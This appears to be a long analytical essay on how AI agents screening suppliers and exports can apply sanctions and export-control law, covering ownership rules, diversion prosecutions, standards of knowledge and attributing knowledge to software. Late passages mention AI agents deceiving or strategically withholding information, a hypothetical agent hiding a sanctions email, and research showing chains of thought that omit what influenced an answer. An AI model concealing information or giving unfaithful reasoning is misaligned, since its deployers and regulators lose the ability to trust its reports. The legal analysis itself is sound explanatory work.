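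The reasonable-person test is the better default for these cases, provided that the hypothetical person has the agent's information and the deployer also runs its own screening. With this test, an agent can prevent the violations that care can prevent without refusing lawful suppliers merely because they come from secretive places. The test is weakest where a single mistake does grave and irreversible harm, as a shipment of missile components might. In such cases there is a strong case for refusing on a weaker suspicion, even if no human exporter would be at fault for going ahead. The test is also needlessly strict for an honest error in customs duty, which the importer can correct by paying what it owes.

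## Checking ownership, end use and other facts the agent cannot see

Under the reasonable-person test, an agent is responsible for facts it could have found out. For the $18,000 invoice, the main fact is who owns the supplier. An agent can download a sanctions list in seconds, and the government that publishes the list vouches for it. Most other records about a company come from the company, and often nobody has checked them.

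Official lists can also lag well behind officials' suspicions. The U.S. Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024 over the possible diversion of Nvidia's AI chips to China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that in June 2025 officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list. The Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license to buy certain American goods, until late November 2026, according to Raj's *Explained*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. During those seventeen months, an agent working for any other supplier would not have found Megaspeed on the list.

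### OFAC's 50 percent rule

A company can be under sanctions without appearing on any list. Under OFAC's 2014 guidance, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. Americans may not deal with a blocked company and must freeze any of its property that they hold.

Suppose a listed party, A, owns 60 percent of a holding company, X. X owns 30 percent of a buyer, and a second listed party, B, owns 25 percent of the buyer. People unconnected to A or B own the other 45 percent.

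A owns more than half of X, so X is also blocked, and OFAC counts all of a blocked company's stake. X's 30 percent and B's 25 percent add up to 55 percent, so the buyer is blocked.

An accountant might multiply along the chain, but that gives the wrong answer under the rule. A's share would be 60 percent of 30 percent, or 18 percent, and adding B's 25 percent would give 43 percent. That total is a fair measure of how much of the buyer's profit belongs to A and B.

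If A held 45 percent of X, X would not be blocked, so none of X's stake would count and the total would fall to B's 25 percent.

Multiplying can also make a buyer look blocked when it isn't. Suppose A owns 30 percent of a different buyer directly, and X, in which A holds 45 percent, owns the other 70 percent. A's economic share is 30 + (0.45 × 70), or 61.5 percent, but OFAC would count only the direct 30 percent, so the buyer would not be blocked. OFAC urges caution with companies in which a blocked person has a large minority stake or control, partly because it may list them later. An American also can't sign a contract with the blocked person, even if that person signs for a company that is not blocked.

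A program can apply the rule to hundreds of companies at once. It marks every listed party, then marks each company in which marked owners directly hold at least 50 percent in total, and repeats the second step until it marks no new companies. The harder part for the agent is getting accurate percentages. In the first example, the answer changes if A's stake in X is actually 49 percent, or if X and B together hold six percentage points less of the buyer than their filings show. An agent with time for only a few inquiries should check figures that could change the answer, and needn't establish whether A's stake in X is 60 percent or 80.

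Shares can also be held in someone else's name. A listed party may have transferred them to a relative the week before the listing, or put them in a trust, and the ownership calculation will then count people who are owners in name only. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million, mainly for managing an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a listed Russian billionaire. Kerimov's nephew acted as go-between, and OFAC found that the firm knew the investment was Kerimov's. An agent reading only the formal ownership papers would not have known this.

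### Control in British and European law

Britain and the European Union also look at who controls a company, so a multinational manufacturer cannot rely only on a correct calculation under OFAC's rule.

| Sanctions law | Ownership threshold | Are different listed owners' stakes added up? | Does control count? | The buyer in the first example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 50 percent or more | Yes | Generally no | Blocked |
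| UK | More than 50 percent | Normally only if the owners act together | Yes | Not owned, but possibly controlled |
| EU | 50 percent or more | Yes | Yes | Probably owned |

The British regulations treat a listed person as controlling a company if they can appoint most of its board, or if it is reasonable to expect that they could, by whatever means, get the company to act as they wish in most cases or in significant respects. EU guidance lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of the directors or the right to use the company's assets. The guidance also lets a payer show that the money would not reach the listed person despite the ownership or control.

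An agent can look up directors, voting rights and sometimes who signs the accounts, but shareholder agreements are usually private, and an understanding between friends may not be written down. The agent has to rely on the company's statement that no such arrangement exists.

English judges have disagreed about how far control extends. In *Mints v. PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), Russian banks were suing Boris Mints and other defendants. Russia's central bank owned nearly all of one claimant. The defendants asked the court to halt the case, arguing that President Putin or the central bank's governor, both listed, controlled that claimant. The Court of Appeal let the case continue, holding that sanctions law did not stop a court from giving judgment for a listed party. It added that the definition of control was wide enough to cover influence through political office. The court recognized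 that Putin might then control every company in Russia, and said the government would have to deal with that consequence. The remarks about control were not necessary to the decision, so they did not bind later courts.

About six weeks later, in *Litasco v. Der Mond*, a High Court judge read the definition more narrowly. Litasco, the trading arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil, was suing an African buyer for unpaid debts, and the buyer argued that Putin controlled Litasco. The judge held that the definition covered influence someone already has over a company, not influence Putin could gain if he chose to take the company over. The government then published guidance that a company's presence in a country does not by itself mean that the country's leader controls it.

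An agent that applied the remarks in *Mints* literally would refuse every Russian company without looking anything up, while one that followed *Litasco* would need evidence of actual influence. The deployer's lawyers should settle this legal question once, before the agent starts work, and the answer has to be kept current. Britain put Lukoil on its sanctions list in October 2025, after which Litasco's ownership was enough to bring it under sanctions and Putin's influence over it no longer mattered.

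### The Affiliates Rule for exports

For years, American export restrictions on companies on the Entity List did not automatically apply to their unlisted subsidiaries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, changed this in September 2025. Its rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list.

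This Affiliates Rule adds listed owners' stakes together, as OFAC does. For example, it covers a company if two companies on the Entity List own 30 and 20 percent of it (National Law Review, 2026). The rule also covers companies owned by parties on a list of military end users and by some of the parties under OFAC sanctions. It applies only to foreign companies and depends on ownership, not control. If several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest generally apply.

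Unlike OFAC's guidance, the rule came with an instruction for cases where the ownership percentage is unknown. Red Flag 29 applies when an exporter knows that a listed party has a stake in a foreign customer but cannot tell whether the stake reaches 50 percent. Before going ahead, the exporter must resolve the doubt, obtain a license or find an exception that covers the sale. Suppose a customer's brochure describes a company on the Entity List as "an investor" but gives no figure, and an agent estimates a 10 percent chance that the stake is large enough. Red Flag 29 applies regardless of that estimate, so the agent must not ship until someone has taken one of those three steps.

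The red flag does not apply when an agent finds no listed owner because it cannot see any owners. But BIS still expected exporters to look. Wiley's *Commerce Expands EAR End-User Controls with New "50 Percent Rule"* quotes BIS as telling exporters that the rule "creates an affirmative duty" to determine the other parties' ownership. A later section discusses how far an agent must pursue a doubt about ownership.

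The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) uses both "through January 10" and "until January 10", so it is slightly unclear whether the rule would return on January 10 or the day after. A cautious exporter would treat January 10 as the first day of the revived rule.

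Lawyers also disagree about what applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues. But DLA Piper's *Expansion of end user controls* (2025) places that red flag in a supplement to part 732 of the export regulations, and BIS's notice suspends the rule's amendments to part 732. The better reading is that Red Flag 29 is suspended too, while the older duty not to ignore warning signs remains. OFAC's own 50 percent rule also still applies.

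Because of the suspension, whether an order needs a license depends partly on when it ships. An order that the agent correctly approves in December may need a license by the time the goods leave in late January. The agent should collect ownership percentages now for any order that will ship after the suspension ends, and check for a new notice before each shipment.

### What company registers leave out

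An agent needs to know who owns the company to apply any of these tests. The obvious source is an official register, but the information the agent can find there depends mostly on the country.

The United States collects very little information about who owns companies. A 2021 law, the Corporate Transparency Act, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there, and even those need not report American owners. The exemption didn't directly affect an ordinary business's agent, because such businesses could never search FinCEN's database. It did remove a record that investigators could have compared with a supplier's answers, and so gave the supplier one less reason to answer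 truthfully. For a company formed in Delaware, an agent can usually confirm that the company exists and find the address for serving legal papers, but it has to rely on what the company says about its owners.

European registers contain more but are harder to access. An EU directive opened beneficial ownership registers to everyone, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision in November 2022. The court, ruling on challenges from Luxembourg, held that public access interfered too much with owners' privacy. Several countries then closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive created a right of access for people with a "legitimate interest" and set a July 2026 deadline for member states to implement it.

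Journalists and campaigners against money laundering can qualify, and so can a business that is about to deal with a company and wants to avoid any link to money laundering. That purpose should also cover sanctions, because the EU has made sanctions violations one of the crimes whose proceeds count as laundered money. The business still has to apply, and the register normally has twelve working days to respond. An agent therefore needs to apply when the company first takes on a supplier, because the day before an invoice is due would normally be too late.

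Britain's register is free and public, and software can access it. But it records people with more than 25 percent of a company, and it gives their holdings in broad bands. Suppose the buyer in the first example is British and X is Cypriot. The register should show A, who has a majority of X, as holding between 25 and 50 percent. B would be missing because B holds exactly 25 percent. An agent might find B in the separate list of shareholders that the company files, but only if the shares are in B's own name. If A held 45 percent of X instead of a majority, A would normally be missing from the register too.

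Since November 2025 Britain has also required new directors and registered owners to prove their identity, with a year's transition for existing ones. This makes it harder to register an invented person or use a stranger's name, but it does not prove that a verified person owns the shares. A listed man's driver can verify his own identity with a genuine passport and still hold the shares for his employer.

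Commercial databases combine registers from many countries and save the agent much searching, but they also copy the gaps in those registers. The bank that OFSI fined in May 2026 had relied on incomplete data of this kind. An agent should therefore distinguish a search that found other owners from one that found no ownership data, since many screening tools report both as "no match".

### End use and a $2.5 billion diversion

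Unlike ownership, end use is still in the future when the goods leave, so no record of it can exist. An exporter relies instead on an end-user statement, in which the buyer names the final recipient, describes what the goods are for and usually promises not to send them elsewhere. An agent can check whether the buyer exists, has a real office at its address and could plausibly need the goods, but it has to take the promise on trust.

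A prosecution that began in New York in March 2026 shows how much false evidence a determined group can supply. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes orders for about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, many containing AI chips that need a license for export to China. A Southeast Asian company that claimed to be the end user bought the servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer.

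According to the indictment, the servers often went from the United States to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan, then to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Moving goods through an intermediate country is called transshipment. At least $510 million worth of servers reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team went to check the servers and counted 2,107, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers were already in China. That December, before a Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera recorded a broker named Ting-Wei Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October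 8, 2026, AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. Of the two others accused, Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and one is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged the manufacturer.

Liaw co-founded the manufacturer and sat on its board. If the allegations are true, an agent handling these orders would have received false end-user records backed by one of the most senior people in its own company. Following the usual advice to confirm a doubtful order with a responsible manager would have made things worse. An agent with access to independent evidence could have done better, for example by comparing the orders with the electricity and floor space at the buyer's data centers. It could also have asked the buyer to switch on a random sample of servers and connect them to the network. This would expose dummy servers, but real servers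 in China could still respond, so the test would also have to establish their location.

Other cases involved cruder deception. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. The Wire China reported from court documents that Hsu told the computer maker Lenovo the end user was an AI company in Thailand. Prosecutors also described vacant office suites used as business addresses and certificates stating that the chips would stay in the United States, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025).

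An agent could have caught some of this. A search of property listings might reveal a vacant suite, which is a warning sign. In another prosecution that EconoTimes describes, the supposed chip buyer was a real-estate business that had never completed a deal. But a reseller with a real office, real customers and a good order history can send a tenth of its stock to China without showing any of those signs. In one Los Angeles case, the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore looked valid when the goods left, and prosecutors said neither destination required a license at the time.

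### The November 2026 chip rules

A restricted company can also use a chip without possessing it. Chinese companies have rented computing capacity from data centers abroad, including in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS previously advised that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

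That changed on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that gives restricted companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and numerical precision. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the capacity among linked sites.

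The seller's agent therefore has to know about its customer's customers, and sometimes about those customers' clients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule can apply where a data center rents chips to an unrestricted company that is training AI models for a Chinese one. The agent cannot look up such a contract. BIS instead expects the exporter to obtain information about the data center's checks, including whether restricted persons own or control any of its customers.

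Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of the forbidden use if the data center will not answer the questionnaire. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the silence as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. An agent might clear the sale with evidence from another source under the second reading, but under neither should it ship on the basis of an unanswered questionnaire.

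A truthful answer can become outdated. If the data center starts serving a restricted company a year later, its owner or operator must obtain a license, even though the chips have not moved. An exporter that ships without a license must warn the recipient about this requirement. An agent that rents out computing capacity for a data center may now need to screen customers to comply with a rule that used to concern only whoever shipped the hardware.

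BIS also asserted that part of this was already the law. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), it has required a license since November 2023 for advanced chips going to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever the companies themselves are. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS maintains that this requirement always covered exports "for" such a company, including when it is the main remote user of a data center. BIS advised exporters that had read the requirement more narrowly to report their violations. To find the affected sales now, an agent would need a record of who would use each data center, not just the result "approved".

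The other main change makes the agent's work easier. Advanced chips now need a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has American headquarters or an American parent and the exporter files monthly reports. (Holland & Knight also lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates.) An agent can now read the destination on the order instead of guessing whether a buyer in Malaysia will forward the chips. But honest buyers in these countries must wait for a license. Smugglers may also respond by naming a sixth country, though BIS can still add more countries to the list.

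### Origin, value, tax residence and licenses

Other hidden facts matter for customs, tax and licensing. An agent can verify some of them much more easily than ownership or end use.

| Fact | What the agent can look up | What it must take on trust | How the evidence fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of goods | Customs rulings on similar goods; factory and shipping records | The supplier's statement of where it made them | The supplier relabels finished goods in a third country |
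| Value of goods | The contract, invoice, payment and market prices | That nobody made a side payment or supplied free materials | Related companies agree on an artificial price |
| Tax residence | A tax number or a certificate from a tax authority | The customer's own declaration | The customer has moved, or directors run the company from another country |
| License status | The regulator's public register | That the license covers this activity | The register is out of date, or an impostor uses a real firm's number |

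License status is usually the easiest of the four to check, because the authority that licenses pharmacists or money transmitters also publishes a register of them. The agent should contact the firm through the details on the register, since an impostor's invoice will show the impostor's own telephone number. The principal often has the missing evidence about value. If a manufacturer sent a supplier free molds for making parts, US customs law generally adds the value of the molds to the price of the parts. The manufacturer's purchasing department will know about the molds even when the agent preparing the customs declaration has seen only the invoice.

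## What counts as knowing, and whose knowledge it is

Whether the manufacturer "knows" about the free molds depends on how sure someone must be to count as knowing, and on whose knowledge the law treats as the company's. Both questions matter to an agent deciding when to refuse. Many rules already contain a standard of belief, and where a rule has none, the agent could borrow one.

### From certainty to suspicion

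Actual knowledge is the hardest standard to meet. When the fact is in the future, the Model Penal Code requires practical certainty. Legislatures require actual knowledge mostly for serious crimes, so that the people punished are those who understood what they were doing.

The American export regulations require a little less. Their definition of knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, compare it with the identical wording that Congress added in 1988 to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials. That wording covers companies that pay a middleman and deliberately avoid asking where the money goes.

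Prosecutors can prove this kind of awareness with circumstantial evidence. In *United States v. Kozeny* (2011), an investor knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state and that privatizations there were especially prone to it. He also knew of press reports about his business partner, and he put shell companies between himself and that partner. Together, these facts helped to show that he was aware of a high probability of bribery.

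In October 2024 BIS told banks that some warning signs may be enough to amount to knowledge. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Calibrating the Crosshairs* (2024) lists four:

- a customer who refuses to give details about end users, end use or ownership
- a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted list
- an address that a listed party also uses, or that BIS has linked to diversion
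- a last-minute change that routes a payment through a different country or company instead of a country of concern

The second sign doesn't easily fit "high probability", because most people whose names resemble a listed name are someone else. BIS presumably meant a resemblance that the bank had failed to explain.

Willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a Hong Kong company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to look for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court held that a person is willfully blind, and not merely reckless or negligent, if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

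A deployer that switches off ownership searches for all its suppliers to save money is therefore not willfully blind if it has no particular reason to think any of them is sanctioned. It probably is willfully blind if it switches off the searches for one supplier after an employee warns that a man on the sanctions list almost certainly owns that supplier.

"More likely than not" means a probability above 50 percent. Civil courts use it to decide disputed facts when the evidence is incomplete. BIS once tried to use it as the test for when an exporter should stop a shipment, although it was not designed for that.

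An exporter can violate a "reason to know" standard without actually knowing where its goods will end up. American sanctions on Iran forbid exporters to ship goods to a third country if they know or have reason to know that the goods are meant for Iran. Epsilon Electronics, a California seller of car stereos, sent 39 shipments to a distributor in Dubai, and OFAC fined it about $4 million. In *Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017), a federal appeals court held that OFAC did not have to prove that any of the goods had reached Iran. Circumstantial evidence, including the distributor's website, could show that Epsilon had reason to know where the goods were going. The court upheld OFAC's finding on 34 shipments but sent the other five back because OFAC had not explained why it discounted emails suggesting that the distributor would sell those goods in Dubai. Epsilon later settled for $1.5 million.

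British law often uses the phrase "reasonable cause to suspect", which also appears in British and European sanctions rules. *R v Lane and Letts* (2018) concerned the parents of a young man who had gone to territory held by Islamic State. Prosecutors charged them with sending him money with reasonable cause to suspect that it might be used for terrorism. The parents argued that the offense required them to have actually suspected this. The UK Supreme Court held that it was enough if a reasonable person with their information would have suspected it. The standard is low because Parliament wanted to cut off such money before anyone could be sure how it would be spent. A jury later convicted the parents over a payment of £223.

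Suspicion requires the lowest probability. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), about a woman accused of helping her husband keep the proceeds of crime, the English Court of Appeal defined it as seeing a "more than fanciful" possibility that the facts in question are true. Being vaguely uneasy is not enough. Britain's money-laundering laws also require a bank to report a customer it suspects, and leave the investigation to the authorities. Such a low standard makes more sense for reporting a customer than for turning one away.

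These standards differ in whose thinking matters as well as in probability. Actual knowledge, awareness of a high probability and suspicion depend on what the person really thought, while reason to know and reasonable cause to suspect depend on what a reasonable person would have thought. A careless clerk who suspects nothing can therefore still have reasonable cause to suspect. The advantage of applying the reasonable-person standards to an AI agent is that nobody has to establish what the software "thought".

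The order is also open to dispute. Carlson and Huneke think regulators may find "high probability" easier to stretch than "reason to know". The same phrase can also mean different things in different rules. The export regulations list "reason to know" as a variant of "knowledge", so there it takes the "high probability" definition, but in the Iran sanctions it is a separate standard. An agent that applied one meaning everywhere would misread some of the rules.

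### The 2004 attempt to lower the standard

In October 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed changing its definition of knowledge. *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". It would also have treated a company as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in its position would have concluded that the fact was more likely than not. The list of red flags would have grown from 12 to 23. BIS intended to leave the standard for crimes unchanged. Exporters explained at length how they would react to the proposed changes.

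BIS maintained that the new wording changed nothing in practice. It argued that companies with good compliance programs already declined a sale or applied for a license when they thought a forbidden use was more likely than not. An exporter in a hurry would not distinguish between the two phrases, and lawyers understood the new one better.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Record of Comments* contains 18 written responses, mostly from companies, trade associations and their lawyers. Several disputed that the two phrases meant the same. The Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, a group of trade associations, pointed out that courts equate "high probability" with "clear and convincing evidence", a standard well above 51 percent. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, a federal office, made a similar point from bankruptcy cases. Lawyers for Computer Associates, a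 software company, objected that BIS was proposing to treat negligence, the failure to see what a reasonable person would see, as knowledge.

The American Bar Association's international law section warned that careful companies may already stop at "more likely than not" because the legal threshold is higher and they want a margin of safety. If the law adopted their threshold, they would have to lower it again to keep that margin, perhaps until they stopped at any evidence at all. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the new standard left no margin, since little separates a fact that is slightly more likely than not from one that is slightly less likely.

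Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, doubted that the concept of "knowledge" suited companies and called it "anthropomorphic". A multinational collects information about customers in many offices and for many purposes, including marketing. To behave like one reasonable person, it would have to gather and connect this information across 90 or more countries in time to stop suspicious orders.

The export rules forbid servicing an item with knowledge that someone has exported or used it unlawfully. Boeing worried that a lower standard of knowledge might force it to stop servicing an airliner that was still carrying passengers for its legitimate owner. It thought that even "high probability" was too low a standard where flight safety was at stake.

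In return, BIS had offered exporters a safe harbor, meaning protection from a later finding that they should have known. To get it, a company had to screen the parties, resolve every red flag and report its reasoning to BIS. But BIS expected to take up to 45 days to review most reports and would not accept a license application for the same deal in the meantime. Nor would the safe harbor protect a company that actually thought a forbidden use was more likely than not. The Industry Coalition compared the offer to a bank that lends only to people who can prove they don't need the money. The semiconductor companies expected to apply for licenses instead.

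Sun and AeA, a technology trade association, wanted a different safe harbor for cheap, uncontrolled goods. An exporter that had checked the customer against the government's lists would need to do nothing more unless it actually knew of a problem. This rule would be easy to program into an agent, but it would protect sales to front companies too new to be listed.

Officials were still considering the comments at a meeting in March 2005. The new definition did not take effect. The regulations still used "high probability" in 2024, when the Institute for Financial Integrity quoted them.

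The companies that commented had an interest in a lenient rule, and their predictions were never tested. Sun's objection is also somewhat weaker now, since an AI agent can search a company's records much faster than its employees could in 2004. The point about margins remains as strong, because a deployer that fears a fine can tell its agent to stop well below whatever standard the law sets, and the agent will apply that instruction to every order.

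### One order, six answers

Suppose a reseller founded last spring orders four milling machines from the manufacturer and says they are for "industrial customers in the region". The delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder, a company that arranges shipping for others. The reseller's name is not on any list, and the manufacturer's agent knows nothing else about it. A vague end use, little business background and a freight forwarder as the final recipient were all on BIS's 2004 list of red flags.

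The agent estimates a 15 percent chance that the machines will go to a missile program, then asks the reseller who its customers are. If the reseller refuses to answer, the estimate rises to 60 percent. If the reseller names a local machine shop, and the shop confirms the order through a number in a public directory, the estimate falls to 1 percent.

| Standard | Before asking (15 percent) | Reseller refuses (60 percent) | Machine shop confirms (1 percent) |
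|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Awareness of a high probability | Not met | Disputed: 60 percent seems too low, but BIS may treat the refusal as enough | Not met |
| More likely than not | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Reason to know | Probably not met | Probably met | Not met |
| Reasonable cause to suspect | Met | Met | Probably not met |
| Suspicion | Met, if an agent can suspect | Met, if an agent can suspect | Unclear: 1 percent may be more than fanciful |

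Before the agent questions the reseller, only the two lowest standards are met. An agent that refused on the basis of either would turn away a new business for being new, being brief and using a forwarder, as many honest resellers do. After the reseller refuses to answer, every standard except actual knowledge is met or arguably met, so an agent that required actual knowledge before refusing would still ship.

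Another problem with suspicion is that good answers may not remove it. The machine shop might be lying, and an agent that can imagine how could suspect it forever. Reasonable cause to suspect is a better standard because an ordinary explanation can remove it. It is a good reason to ask a question but a poor reason to refuse outright when the rule sets a higher standard. That objection doesn't apply to the EU's asset freeze, which requires only reasonable cause to suspect. For no-fault rules, the agent needs a numerical threshold, which the next section works out.

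Willful blindness would become relevant if a salesperson, almost certain that the machines were for missiles, told the agent not to discuss the reseller's customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave nearly the same example in 2004, when it warned companies not to tell their sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use. An agent's instructions can also discourage that discussion.

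### When one person acts and another knows

An employee who acts for a company often lacks relevant knowledge that a colleague has. Under ordinary agency law, though, the company generally knows what its employees learn in doing their jobs. If an accounts clerk reads an email in which the supplier calls the listed man "our owner", the manufacturer knows it too, even if the clerk tells nobody. Lawyers call this imputing the clerk's knowledge to the company. Without this rule, a company could profit from its employees' actions while disclaiming their knowledge. The rule has an exception for an employee who is working against the company, such as a clerk whom the supplier has bribed.

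Whether this rule covers software is less clear. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that legal agency begins with an agreement in which the agent consents to act under the principal's control. Software gives no such consent and faces no penalties for misbehaving. But a court might not need to decide whether the manufacturer's AI is an agent in this sense. Companies are also charged with notice of what is in their own records (O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 1952 New Jersey decision), and the email is in the manufacturer's records whether a person or the AI read it.

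Imputation works best when agents pass on what they learn. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents can already deceive people and strategically withhold information. A deployer whose agent hid the email might compare the agent to the bribed clerk and ask for the same exception. Courts may be unsympathetic, since the deployer chose the agent, set its permissions and could have read its logs.

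Criminal law has long covered the opposite case, in which the person who acts knows nothing. In *R v Michael*, an 1840 English case, a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where a small child found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, just as if she had given the poison herself, because the child was an innocent agent. An employee who knows the man is listed and tells an AI agent that lacks this information to pay him is in the mother's position, and can't use the agent's ignorance as a defense.

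Guilt is harder to assign when the agent has read the email and no human has. No employee has acted willfully, so a prosecutor would have to build the case against the company.

*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the best-known attempt to attribute to a company knowledge that no single employee had in full. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to file the reports legally required for such sums. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew at work, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide up information and should not escape liability by doing so.

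*Operational Agency* (2026) describes the result as a single corporate "mind", which can have a guilty state of mind that no employee had. Other courts have been more cautious. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a jury add together pieces of innocent knowledge to find that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. English criminal law traditionally went further in the company's favor and looked only at its "directing mind", usually its most senior people. Since 2023, the conduct of senior managers can also make a company guilty of many economic crimes. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) contrasts these two approaches and questions whether either suits a company that spreads its thinking across people and AI systems.

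An AI agent could make collective knowledge less of a fiction. Suppose one employee has a shareholder register showing that a holding company owns the supplier, and another has a letter showing that the listed man owns the holding company. Neither employee knows anything alarming. If the agent reads both documents before paying, the prosecutor no longer has to combine what different employees knew, but must still show that having both facts amounts to knowing that the listed man indirectly owns the supplier.

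### What a program knows

The leading decision on attributing knowledge to programs is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program that set prices without human involvement. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems emptied the market of normal orders. B2C2's program fell back on a price that its programmer had set for such emergencies and sold ether, a digital currency, for about 250 times the market rate. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

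Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 must have known that the buyers were making a mistake. But no human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened. The majority held that the court should look at the programmer's state of mind, from the writing of the program until the trades. The programmer had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 if market data failed, not to exploit anyone's error, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

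The majority's approach suited B2C2's program because the program was deterministic. The same inputs always gave the same result, so the programmer had in effect decided in advance what it would do. Nobody decides in advance what a language model will do with a particular invoice. The model's developer has never heard of the supplier, and the employee who wrote the agent's instructions may have done so months before the email arrived. A court that looked only at what these people knew would find that none of them knew about the listed man. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that treating the programmer's intention as the algorithm's is a fiction, and that it becomes more strained the further the system departs from what its makers expected.

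O'Keefe and colleagues suggest looking at the AI's own knowledge instead. An AI could be treated as "knowing" any information it received as input while doing the task, and perhaps also information from its later training or information that appeared often in its original training data. They present this rule as one option among several and are not confident that it is the best.

The rule is attractive in practice because, if the deployer keeps logs, an investigator can establish exactly what the agent received and when, which is rarely possible with a clerk. The email in the manufacturer's file would count as known, which seems right, but other cases are more awkward.

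Suppose the only mention of the listed man is in a footnote on page 312 of a file that the agent loaded before paying. The agent would have actual knowledge of the footnote, but a clerk who was given the same file and never reached page 312 would not. Or suppose a competitor emails the agent, falsely claiming that the listed man owns the supplier. Because the claim is false, the agent can know at most that someone made it.

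In the earlier example of OFAC's 50 percent rule, the agent's file gives the three shareholdings that matter, but no document states that the buyer is blocked. The agent has received every fact needed to work this out, but a rule about inputs doesn't establish whether it also knows the conclusion.

The rule can also miss information that the company's system received but the paying agent did not. An agent may read the email on Monday and pay the invoice on Friday in a new session, with no memory of the email. Or a second agent may read the email and give the paying agent a summary that omits the relevant information. Treating everything that any of the company's agents has read as company records would close this gap.

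A more basic difficulty is that the footnote may be in the material the model is processing and still have no effect on its decision. The model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, is some evidence of what affected the decision. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if an agent writes that its payment will produce a certain result, this is good evidence that it "knew" so. But they warn against treating an innocent-looking chain of thought as proof of innocence. They cite a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who steered models toward wrong answers by, for example, making "A" the right answer to every sample question. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern that had influenced them.

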